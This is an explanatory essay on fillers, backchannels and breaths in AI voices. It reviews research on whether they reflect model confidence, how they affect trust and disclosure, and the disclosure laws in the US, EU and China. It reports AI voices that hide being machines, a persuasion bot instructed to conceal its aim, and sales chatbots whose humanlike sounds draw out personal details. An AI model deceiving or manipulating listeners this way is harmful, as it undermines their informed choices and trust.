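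Most research on whether models can express their own uncertainty concerns text. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared how decisively 16 language models worded their answers with how confident the models were. They estimated confidence by having a model answer the same question 20 more times and checking how many of the new answers agreed with the original. They then scored the match between wording and confidence from 0 to 1. A model that chose its wording at random would score about 0.5.

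Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 and often gave very decisive answers when very uncertain. Liu and colleagues then tried different instructions on five of the models, including one that allowed filler words as a sign of uncertainty. The filler instruction raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 compared with a basic request to express doubt, with the largest gain, from 0.57 to 0.65, for GPT-4o mini. A language model can therefore make its written fillers slightly more informative when a developer asks it to. Fillers had no special advantage, since worked examples with step-by-step reasoning improved the scores by at least as much in all five models.

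This way of measuring confidence has two drawbacks for a voice assistant. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as confident, so an "um" based on the measure would not warn anyone about the model's most consistent mistakes. Generating 20 extra answers before each spoken reply would also take too long. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a possible alternative, which is to train a model to produce a special marker when it becomes uncertain during its reasoning. A developer could have the voice say "um" whenever the marker appeared, and the hesitation would then have a known cause inside the system.

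Listeners would also need an "um" to mean roughly the same thing from one subject to the next. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this for written phrases such as "I think" in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence when it used the phrase on one set of questions, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the phrase on other questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction for GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.11 for questions from the same set and 0.26 for questions from a different set. If spoken fillers vary as much, someone who has learned what an assistant's "um" means when it talks about recipes could misjudge it when it talks about medicines.

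Models can also learn to express doubt without becoming less confident. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied two models that reason in writing before answering questions about images, often using expressions such as "wait" and "let me recheck". They stopped each model just before such an expression and again at the end of the sentence to measure its confidence in its answer. Confidence barely changed after 78.5% of the hesitations in one model and 49% in the other. Neither model became systematically less confident after hesitating.

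This result suggests that a model could learn to say "hmm" from recordings without becoming any less sure of its answer. But Yang and colleagues also found that the models' confidence ratings depended very little on their reasoning, and even rose when the researchers hid all of it from them. The ratings may therefore have been unreliable, and the written hesitations may have reflected a difficulty that the ratings didn't reflect. To find out, researchers would have to check whether answers with more hesitations were wrong more often.

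No one appears to have published a comparable test on speech, comparing a voice model's spoken "um"s with its measured confidence. But developers can deliberately link hesitation to uncertainty. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) used Microsoft's text-to-speech software to convey the uncertainty of temperature forecasts by adding pauses, slowing the speech and slightly lowering the pitch of important words. The voice's hesitation represented uncertainty in the forecast, unlike an "um" added to make an assistant sound relaxed.

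### What "mhmm" tells the speaker

A backchannel such as "mhmm" affects the person who is talking. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) examined conversations in which one person told a story and another listened, and they treated the listener as a participant who can influence how the narrator tells the story. A caller who mentions a penicillin allergy and hears "mhmm" has a reason to move on without repeating it, and may therefore give the system less information than if the system had stayed silent.

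"Mhmm" could mean that the system has detected speech, that it has recognised the words, or that it has understood them and will use them later. A caller who mentions an allergy is relying on the third meaning. But a system could time its murmurs well without recognising any words, by responding to the short pauses and changes of pitch at the end of a phrase.

The reasoning about "um" also applies to "mhmm". Suppose a caller on a bad line gives a system 100 details and the system misses ten of them. If it says "mhmm" after 60 of the details based on timing alone, it will have missed about six of those 60. The chance that a detail was lost is 10% whether or not the caller hears "mhmm", so the sound is uninformative. If the system instead says "mhmm" after 60 details, but only ones it has recorded, all ten missed details are among the other 40. The caller then has good reason to repeat whatever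 got no response.

GPT-Live improves on the timing-only system in one respect, because the model that times its murmurs also processes the caller's words. But the murmur may come before the larger background model has received anything. Researchers could test this by making the words in a recording unintelligible while keeping its rhythm and melody. If the system murmured as often as it did with the original recording, its "mhmm" would show only that it had detected speech.

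Even if a system says "mhmm" only when it has recognised the words, the caller can't easily check what it heard, because "mhmm" fits almost any sentence. The system would make the same sound if it heard "fifteen" when the caller said "fifty". Replying "fifteen milligrams, got it" would expose the mistake but interrupt the caller. A well-timed gasp or laugh is somewhat better evidence that the system understood, since it has to suit what the caller said, but the system might be reacting only to the caller's tone.

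A human "mhmm" is also unreliable, since people sometimes say it when they aren't paying attention. But a person who said it after hearing about an allergy would find it awkward to deny having been told, and the caller could hold them responsible. If a machine said it, the caller may be unable to show that it did, since a transcript may omit the sound.

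## Trust and attachment when listeners know it is a machine

Listeners who know that a voice comes from a machine won't take its breaths or "um"s as signs of a human speaker, but the sounds may still lead them to trust the machine, enjoy its company or tell it more than they meant to. The evidence comes from very different settings, including a picture-naming game, a shooting game and business calls to Chinese truck drivers, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

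### Fillers and perceived competence

Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, had people in Ireland play an online game with a computer voice. Each player saw a grid of simple drawings, and the player and the voice took turns naming one for the other to pick out. The voice said "uh" or "um" before naming its drawing for some players and spoke fluently for the others.

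The researchers had recorded the synthetic speech in advance, so no "um" reflected real hesitation. Before and after the game, players filled in the same questionnaire about what they expected of a machine as a conversation partner.

The analysis covers 56 people, 30 who heard the fluent voice and 26 who heard the hesitant one. Ratings of competence and dependability fell significantly after the game among players who heard the fluent voice, but hardly changed among the others. Ratings of human-likeness did not differ significantly.

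The fillers therefore didn't raise anyone's opinion of the machine, but they seem to have prevented disappointment, and not by making the voice seem more human. This surprised Jacka and colleagues, who had expected the hesitant voice to seem less competent. They suggest that hesitation suited the game because each side could see some drawings that the other couldn't, so a voice that paused may have seemed more aware of the difficulty.

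The comparison is fair because both groups played the same game, but it is small and rests on one short session. Players also never learned whether they had picked the right drawings, so they had little except the sound of the voice to judge its competence by. This limits how far the result applies to longer use, when people would notice mistakes. But the result also shows that a meaningless "um" can affect a judgement when better evidence is missing. The researchers warn against using fillers to influence trust in healthcare, education or finance.

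The experiment also tested whether the fillers changed how players spoke to the machine, such as whether players said "small bone" when only they could see a larger one. The estimates were too uncertain to tell, so the experiment is evidence about what people say they think of a voice but not about how far they rely on it.

Other studies of fillers have had less favourable results. *Should Agents Speak Like, um, Humans?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2009) reports a preliminary experiment with an animated character that said "um" and "uh", with eye movements modelled on those of people who hesitate. The experiment found "mixed attitudes" towards the character. Fillers also did not make the characters tested by Maslych and colleagues seem more competent.

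Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A speaker who hesitates over the name of a drawing loses little credibility, but hesitating over a fact suggests that the speaker doesn't know it. If the effect depends on the task, there is no general answer to whether fillers make a machine seem more competent, and a developer would have to test them in the task the voice will perform.

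Some of the trust also comes from having a voice at all. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 people used a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech. People who also heard the answers rated the system as more humanlike and its information as more accurate. A voice assistant with every "um" removed would still have this advantage over a text chatbot.

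### A breathing assistant that asks to be switched off

The most direct test of breathing is *What if HAL breathed?* (Loddo, 2023), a master's thesis from Utrecht University. Loddo built a shooting game in which an AI assistant called Psyche talks to the player and controls their weapons. In the second level, the enemies are AI robots. Psyche expresses sympathy for them and asks the player to switch it off so that it won't hurt them. A player who agrees can no longer shoot and will probably lose.

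Loddo generated Psyche's lines with the speech generator Bark, which adds breaths automatically, and made a second version by silencing the breaths. The two versions were otherwise identical, which is rare in studies of synthetic voices. Of the 75 players in the analysis, 38 heard the version with breaths and 37 heard the one without. All of them knew that Psyche was an AI.

Players rated the voice with breaths as more natural than the one with its breaths silenced, at 3.47 out of 5 compared with 2.81. This is the thesis's most secure finding, although silencing a breath leaves a gap that may sound like a recording fault, which could have lowered the silenced voice's score.

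The experiment was designed around whether players would grant the assistant Psyche's request to be switched off. Loddo expected them to grant it more often when they heard Psyche breathing, but they granted it less often. Thirteen of the 38 players who heard breathing switched Psyche off (34%), compared with 24 of the 37 who heard no breathing (65%).

The thesis nevertheless concludes that breathing increased empathy, based on the reasons players gave for switching the assistant off. Seven of the ten players who explained why they switched off the breathing assistant mentioned empathy or guilt, compared with four of the 18 who explained why they switched off the other version. Another seven of those 18 said simply that they had done what the assistant asked, a reason nobody gave for the breathing version.

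The 70% and 22% figures leave out players who refused the request, and the breaths had already affected who refused. Counting all the players, seven of 38 (18%) reported switching off the breathing assistant out of empathy or guilt, compared with four of 37 (11%) for the silent one. A difference of three people is too small to support the conclusion. Breathing might have made players fonder of Psyche and so less willing to lose it, but those who refused mostly said they needed it to win or didn't believe it had feelings.

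The experiment is good evidence that people notice breaths and prefer a voice that has them, and that breaths can change what people do in an emotional situation. It gives little evidence that breathing makes people feel for a machine.

### Enjoyment, perceived risk and openness

A humanlike voice might also make people less cautious simply by being pleasant. In October 2026, KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* publicised a University of Kansas study in which Andrew Chen and colleagues surveyed 277 users of voice assistants. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and people who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to give it up. Humanlike qualities were linked to perceived risk only through enjoyment. If enjoyment is what makes users less cautious, telling them that the voice is artificial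 would do little, because they can know this and still enjoy it.

However, the study can't establish that the voice caused any of this. Chen's team used structural equation modelling, which checks whether a proposed chain of causes fits the correlations in the data. The same correlations could arise if people who worry little about security enjoy their assistants more and describe them more warmly. "Humanlike" covered appearance and personality as well as voice, and the team didn't compare assistants with and without breaths or fillers. The headline overstates the findings, because the survey recorded how risky people thought their assistants were, not whether they ignored any particular danger.

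A journalist's experience with ChatGPT concerns the sounds more directly, but it is only one person's. In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT's new voice*, Becca Caddy describes being so irritated by the fillers that the conversation turned into counting them. Caddy counted more than 100 across the voices in around 20 minutes. One voice, Maple, said "hmmm" 20 times in about five minutes. Another, Arbor, used far fewer fillers but paused in odd places.

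Caddy never believed that a person was speaking and disliked the fillers throughout, yet began to talk more naturally and openly about the week ahead. Someone can be annoyed by a voice and still open up to it, so asking users only whether they liked the fillers could miss part of the effect. But Caddy had no voice without fillers to compare it with, and many people relax after talking to anything for 20 minutes, especially about something as familiar as their own plans. The fillers may have made no difference, or Caddy may have opened up in spite of them.

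### What OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores measure

OpenAI's published "emotional reliance" scores for GPT-Live measure how safe the model's replies are, not whether the new voice makes people more attached. OpenAI transcribed recordings that users had agreed to share, had each model respond, and graded the responses for safety, with a maximum score of 1. The older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88 and GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.78, the same as its predecessor.

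On prompts that OpenAI generated to cover difficult cases, however, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 and Advanced Voice Mode 0.72. OpenAI says that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe replies, so good results on the generated prompts may not carry over. It also built the real-user test around cases that the older voice mode was not yet handling ideally. This should have favoured the newer model, but it showed no advantage on emotional reliance in that test.

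Neither score measures how many users become attached to the voice. A model could score well for telling a lonely user to phone a friend, but say it in a voice so warm that the user would rather keep talking to the model. To find out whether the listening sounds contribute to attachment, OpenAI would have to follow users for weeks, playing the sounds to only some of them, and compare how the two groups felt and how long they talked.

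### What happens to a call when the machine identifies itself

Companies have a financial reason to care about disclosure. In *Machines vs. Humans*, an early field experiment, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

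That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because few people had held a useful conversation with a machine in 2019 and many more have since. The size of the loss may also be specific to sales calls, which people often want an excuse to end.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested disclosure and fillers together with YunYou Freight, a Chinese company that matches truck drivers with loads. The company's chatbot called 11,000 drivers, asked whether they were still driving a certain route, and offered them a load. The journal issue is from January 2026, but the calls took place in 2022 or earlier, before the current generation of voice models.

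The company randomly assigned each driver to one of six versions of the call: a plain call, or one of five that added disclosure, fillers such as "that, uh", interjections such as "well" and "super!", or some combination of these. The chatbot didn't need the fillers, since it already had the details of the load when it hesitated over them. The table gives Xu and colleagues' estimates of how each version differed from the plain call, in percentage points.

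| Added to the plain call | Drivers who responded | Drivers inclined to accept the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Fillers and interjections | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Fillers, interjections and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure alone reduced responses because drivers hung up, but by far less than the loss of sales in 2019 would suggest. In calls where the chatbot identified itself, adding fillers and interjections raised responses by about 13 points and interest in the load by about 14. Telling drivers that the caller was a machine therefore did not remove the effect of the humanlike sounds.

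*Making voice chatbots more effective by design* (2023), from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, reports that the humanlike sounds worked about equally well with or without disclosure. This is accurate for interest in the load, which was 13.3 points higher than with the plain call without disclosure and 15 points higher with it. It is less accurate for responses, where disclosure cut the gain from 7.3 points to 1.8. Some drivers still hung up when they learned that the caller was a machine, regardless of how it spoke.

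Xu and colleagues think the sounds worked by increasing trust, and report that drivers told the humanlike versions of the chatbot more about themselves. In a sample call, a driver with no interest in the route still tells the chatbot where the truck is, where it is heading and when it will arrive. Sharing this was harmless in that call and could bring the driver more work, but a malicious caller could use the same method to collect other kinds of information.

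The sounds may also have made the disclosure easier to miss. In the sample call that combines disclosure with humanlike speech, the chatbot says "Eh, that, uh" before its greeting, so the driver hears it hesitate before learning that it is a machine. It then introduces itself as an AI customer service and, in its next turn, as "the dispatcher", which is normally a person's job. Some drivers may have decided that they were talking to a human after all. Response rates can't show how many did, but the company could ask drivers after the call whether they thought they had spoken to a person or a machine.

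YunYou adopted the humanlike design. Among 572 drivers its chatbot called both before and after the change, responses rose by about 7 points and interest in loads by about 12. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because no group of drivers kept the old voice, and demand for loads may have changed in the meantime.

In a field study, *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a voice chatbot persuaded customers better with plain statements than with questions, and with a gentle or stern tone than with a flirtatious one. Manner can therefore change what customers do even when it doesn't change the offer. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field trial of an AI agent that phones a technology company's customers to arrange appointments. Some customers will hear an extra sentence explaining why the company uses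 AI for the call, which may show whether giving a reason reduces the drawbacks of disclosure.

### Labels that tell people what they already know

Disclosure can also fail to change anything because it tells people only what they already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat in writing with a bot that argued for a government policy. One group received no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

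Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without disclosure and by 13.1 with the label, but by only 6.3 among people who had read the instructions. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI.

The label might matter more on the telephone, where a lifelike voice leaves people unsure whether they are talking to a machine. The written experiment is a closer match for users who open a voice assistant themselves, and it suggests that repeating "I'm an AI" would have little effect on how persuasive the assistant is. The experiment didn't test voices, and it can't show which part of the instructions made people more resistant. Being told that the bot would hide its purpose might make anyone wary.

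### Does disclosure solve the problem?

The drivers who hung up are a good argument for disclosure, because the announcement let them act on something that mattered to them. Drivers who stayed on the line had the same choice. If they then found a voice that says "um" easier to talk to, it is hard to say that anyone wronged them, just as a cheerful shop assistant doesn't wrong a customer who knows that cheerfulness is part of the job. Natale's banal deception is mostly of this kind, and people who enjoy it would lose something if companies had to make every assistant sound flat.

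But announcing that a voice is a machine corrects only the belief that the speaker is human. Players in the experiment by Jacka and colleagues were rating a machine, and they still judged it differently depending on whether it hesitated.

Companies can also use the sounds to win back business they lose by disclosing that the voice is a machine. UNC Kenan-Flagler openly recommends this, presenting humanlike speech as a way to be honest about using a machine and still get good results. Whether this is fair depends on why people were hanging up. If drivers rejected the chatbot out of prejudice, the fillers helped them consider a load they might want. If they had good reasons not to deal with a machine, such as not wanting a recording of their movements, the fillers undermined a choice that disclosure was meant to give them. The researchers didn't ask drivers for their reasons, and those who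 stayed on the line probably included both kinds.

Telling listeners that a voice is a machine therefore corrects mistakes about what it is but does little to correct misplaced trust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that people resist influence better when they know what a system is designed to do. For a voice, that could mean telling users that its murmurs are there to keep them talking, or that its "um"s don't indicate uncertainty. No one appears to have tested such a statement on a voice assistant, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may start to ignore a warning they have heard many times.

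## What disclosure laws require of AI voices

Most new laws on AI voices require only that someone tell the listener the voice is a machine's. None of the main disclosure laws in the United States, the European Union or China mentions breaths or hesitations. These sounds can still matter in a legal dispute, because they make a machine harder to recognise and may show what its maker intended.

The rules are easiest to compare using two versions of the same phone call. In the unannounced call, a software agent phones a hair salon for a customer, says "um" before the date and "mm-hmm" while the receptionist checks the diary, and never reveals that it is a machine. In the announced call, the agent opens with "Hello, this is an AI system calling for Anna Weber" and then makes the same sounds.

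### California's bot law and the intent to mislead

California was the first American state to require bots to identify themselves, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. The law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. Its central provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the person using the bot is also trying to deceive the recipient about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

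Fillers such as "um" could help to prove the intent to mislead. A prosecutor would have strong evidence if a developer's instructions showed that the fillers were added so that receptionists would take the voice for a person, but much weaker evidence if they were added because callers found fluent speech tiring.

But this intent is not enough by itself. In the unannounced call, the agent conceals what it is, but everything it says about the appointment is true. If the caller's identity counted as part of the content, as a prosecutor might argue, the condition about content would be pointless, because any bot that hid its identity would automatically meet it.

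It is also doubtful that the law covers phone calls. Its definition of a bot, quoted in Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), begins "an automated online account". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) gives the law's definition of "online" as appearing on "any public-facing Internet Web site, Web application, or digital application". The customer may have requested the booking in an app, but the receptionist only has a telephone. *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), a commentary on the bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, discussed Google Duplex as something later proposals might cover, which suggests the firm didn't think SB 1001 already did.

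The unannounced call therefore probably doesn't break SB 1001, and the announced call certainly doesn't. The law also gives individuals no right to sue. Mondaq suggests that regulators and plaintiffs might use California's unfair competition law instead, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation when public prosecutors sue.

A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed the intent test. As introduced, it required a bot to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked, and not try to mislead anyone about its identity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave humanlike voices as one reason for the change. It cited a demonstration by the startup Sesame AI, whose voice imitated breathing, chuckling, and stumbling over words. The committee worried that people who mistook such a voice for a person's would reveal passwords or financial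 details.

The bill's duty not to mislead might have covered an "um" that a company added to disguise a machine. It would usually have made little difference, because a company that skipped the announcement would already have broken the bill's first requirement. The bill also still defined a bot as an "automated online account", so it might not have covered the phone calls that worried the committee. The Senate Committee on Appropriations warned of potentially significant costs to the courts in *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to the legislative record for the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

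### California's rules for customer service and companions

California passed a law on customer service in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives the full text. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must not represent a customer service chatbot as human. They must also disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably take it for a human. The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a chatbot that talks on the phone needs a spoken one. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

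The test depends on how the chatbot seems to a reasonable person, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent. Breaths and fillers matter most under this test. A company with a flat, mechanical voice might argue that nobody would take it for a person, but that argument gets harder to make as the voice gains realistic hesitations. Listener experiments leave it unclear how much harder, since a voice without breaths or fillers can also pass as human.

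The ban on representing a chatbot as human is separate from the duty to disclose. Even so, a court would probably reject the argument that a breath violates the ban after an announcement, because the customer has already been told plainly that the speaker is not human. The ban is better suited to a chatbot that claims to be a person, or gives itself a surname and talks about its children.

Neither version of the booking call seems to fall under AB 1609, because the receptionist is not a customer of the company that runs the agent. If the salon belonged to a very large chain and its own AI answered the phone, the law would protect callers trying to book. The same "um" would then help determine whether the chain had to disclose that the voice was an AI.

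California also regulates companion chatbots, which keep up a personal relationship with their users. The law on them passed in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025). It too requires disclosure when a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The state has since added duties for companion chatbots available to children, including risk assessments and age checks, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

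### Utah, Maine and New York

Other states have chosen different triggers for disclosure, as the table shows. It includes California's companion law for comparison.

| Law | Who must disclose, and when | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | A business using generative AI in a consumer transaction, if the person clearly asks; members of licensed professions, at the start of high-risk interactions | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
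| Maine (2025) | Anyone using a chatbot to trade with a consumer, if a reasonable consumer might take it for a human | Counts as an unfair trade practice |
| New York, AI companions (2025) | The operator, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California, companion chatbots (2025) | The operator, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; also every three hours for users it knows are minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

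In Utah, a business outside the licensed professions has to disclose that a voice is AI only when somebody asks, and people ask only if they suspect something. Convincing fillers and hesitations may prevent that suspicion, so a business with a more realistic voice may have to disclose less often. Utah does protect businesses from enforcement if they disclose at the outset and throughout the conversation.

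Maine's law uses a test similar to the one in AB 1609, and its definition of a chatbot includes spoken conversation. New York's companion law requires an operator to give the notice even if the companion has a robotic voice, so adding or removing breaths doesn't change that duty.

These laws may not cover an AI that calls a salon to book an appointment. New York's law covers systems that remember users and sustain a personal dialogue with them, which a booking agent doesn't do. Maine's and Utah's laws protect consumers, but a receptionist answering a salon's phone is working for a business. The laws can therefore protect the salon's customers but not the receptionist, whom critics of Duplex most wanted to protect. More state laws may follow. 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI* reports on a Texas bill that would require businesses to disclose AI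 to their customers.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule fits the booking call much better because it protects any "natural person" who interacts directly with an AI system, including a receptionist. The rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that develops the system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. Providers outside the EU must comply too if people in the EU use the system's output.

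The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines give agents that make bookings as an example of systems the article covers. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will deal with a person, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever the agent is reasonably likely to be dealing with one.

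The Commission expects an explicit spoken disclosure at the start of a phone call, with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. It accepts a distinctive tone in addition to this statement, but not in place of it. Some critics faulted Duplex for lacking such a tone, or "earcon", but adding one alone would not have satisfied these guidelines.

The Commission also rejects vague signals, such as generic references to an "assistant". The opening Google tested in 2018 might therefore fail, because it identified Duplex only as "the Google Assistant" and the customer only as "a client". The announced call opens with the words "AI system" and the customer's name.

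A provider doesn't have to disclose that its system is a machine if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard borrowed from EU consumer law. In the Commission's view, the provider should work out who is likely to encounter the system and whether an average member of that audience would recognise it as a machine. Speech patterns and tone of voice are relevant, and the Commission contrasts a "robot voice" with a "genuine human-sounding voice". An added "um" is part of a speech pattern, so it weakens a provider's claim that its system is obviously a machine.

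In practice, fillers may not change whether an AI voice must disclose that it is a machine, because the Commission interprets the exception narrowly. There must be "almost no doubt left" that the other party is a machine, and knowing that AI agents exist doesn't mean people recognise one when they meet it. The Commission also rules out the exception for systems open to the general public when the audience includes children, elderly people or others who would find the machine less obvious. A booking agent could reach almost anyone who answers a business phone, so disclosure would be wise even if its voice is flat. The Commission's examples of obvious machines are mostly specialised, such as a coding assistant for professional developers or a character in a single-player video game.

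Breaths and fillers could matter more after the call has begun. A provider must also ensure disclosure when someone asks what the system is, or when the conversation suggests that they are confused about it. Suppose the receptionist missed the opening, hears the agent hesitate, and says, "Take your time, I know it's hard to plan with kids." The agent should then explain again that it is an AI. A voice full of human hesitations will probably cause this confusion more often, giving its provider more chances to miss a required disclosure.

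As the Commission interprets Article 50, only the unannounced call breaches it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The receptionist could complain to the national authority that enforces the Act.

The Commission says that disclosure is meant to help people avoid relying too much on AI systems and adjust their trust. An "um" added for effect works against this aim when it makes a reliable date sound doubtful. However, this part of the article only requires the agent to reveal that it is artificial, and does not require its hesitations to match its uncertainty.

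### The EU's duty to mark synthetic audio

Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio, including speech and any simulated breaths, so that software can recognise it, and to provide a way to detect it. The marking and detection duties started on 2 August 2026 for new systems, but the EU gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. This extension did not apply to the spoken announcement.

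A mark that only software can read doesn't help a receptionist during a call, and the European Commission says explicitly that such marks can't replace telling the person. A mark could help someone who later receives a recording work out where it came from. Detecting a mark also avoids the problem with using breaths as evidence, because it relies on a deliberate signal instead of a flaw that the next model may not have.

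The Commission exempts audio that people hear immediately and nobody records, stores or passes on, if marking it isn't technically feasible and listeners know it is synthetic. The unannounced call can't qualify, because the receptionist doesn't know the voice is synthetic. The announced call might qualify, but not if the company records it, as Google has said it does with some of its calls.

California is also moving towards embedded disclosures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In* reports that the state enacted SB 1000, which widens its AI Transparency Act by removing a threshold of one million monthly users. The revised law focuses on disclosures embedded in the content rather than ones people can see or hear. These may help trace a clip, but they don't warn someone on the phone that the voice is AI.

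### AI voices in American phone calls

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates AI voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the act. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using one, and must say at the start of the message who is responsible for the call. The ruling covers honest callers who haven't obtained consent as well as scammers, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as outlawing AI robocalls used for scams.

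An AI voice counts as artificial under this rule whether or not it includes breaths and fillers, and whether or not anyone takes it for a person. Announcing that the caller is an AI makes little difference either, because that doesn't amount to getting someone's consent to the call.

For both versions of the booking call, the type of phone line called matters more. The main restrictions protect mobile numbers and home lines, so a call to the salon's landline may fall outside them. If the salon is one hairdresser with a mobile phone, the company would need consent. It could argue that a hairdresser who advertises the number for bookings has agreed to receive booking calls, but agreeing to calls from customers doesn't obviously cover calls from machines. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and courts can triple that sum if the caller broke the law wilfully.

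Federal trial judges could disagree with the ruling on AI voices, because the US Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that they don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. In August 2024, the FCC proposed a rule closer to the European one. Callers would have to say at the start of a call that it uses AI. The FCC also wanted to protect people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI voices to make their own calls.

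California has a separate rule for automatic dialling machines that play recorded messages. The call must open with a natural, unrecorded voice that explains the call, asks whether the person agrees to hear the message, and discloses any use of an artificial voice in it. The California Legislature defines an artificial voice as one that AI has generated or significantly altered. An AI booking agent produces its replies during the conversation instead of playing a recorded message, so the rule probably doesn't apply to it. The rule still shows that a legislature can require a real human voice at the start of a call, and an AI voice wouldn't meet that requirement, however realistic its breathing.

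### China's labels for synthetic audio

Since September 2025, China has required providers to give AI-generated content an implicit label in the file's data, much like the European mark, and an explicit label that people can notice. For audio, the explicit label can be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. The accompanying national standard specifies a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is "AI" in Morse code.

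A rhythm of beeps has an advantage over a voice's natural quality, since it means the same thing however human the speech around it becomes. But a receptionist who doesn't know the convention might mistake the beeps for a fault on the line. The European Commission treats such sounds as insufficient by themselves for a similar reason, since a person has to understand the disclosure.

If the labelling rules apply to live calls as they do to other synthetic speech, the unannounced call lacks an explicit label. The announced call has a spoken label, and the hesitations that follow do not invalidate it. The rules list no separate fines for audio and leave penalties to existing laws.

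In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication style and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to tell users clearly that they were dealing with AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A humanlike manner helps determine which services the draft covers. A companion that sighs at bad news fits the description well. The booking agent talks like a human but offers no emotional relationship, so it probably falls outside the rules.

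### Consumer law and what a sound implies

General consumer law can reach further than the disclosure rules because it covers any misleading impression, not only the impression that a machine is human. Under a 1983 policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so a seller can deceive people without making a false statement. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

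This test is close to the argument about implicit misrepresentation, but it also requires that the false impression matter to somebody's decision. An "um" that doesn't affect anyone's decision isn't deceptive under this test, even if it falsely suggests that the speaker is struggling.

In the unannounced call, the voice and its hesitations imply that a person is calling. The company could reply that the receptionist would have made the same booking for a machine, so the impression wasn't material. Its own records might contradict this. Google said that people hung up on a plainly digital voice, and truck drivers in China hung up when a chatbot identified itself. If a company leaves out the announcement because it expects people to hang up, it can hardly argue that the information doesn't matter to them. The hesitations could also strengthen the case against the company, because the FTC infers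 that an implied claim is material when there is evidence that the seller intended to make it.

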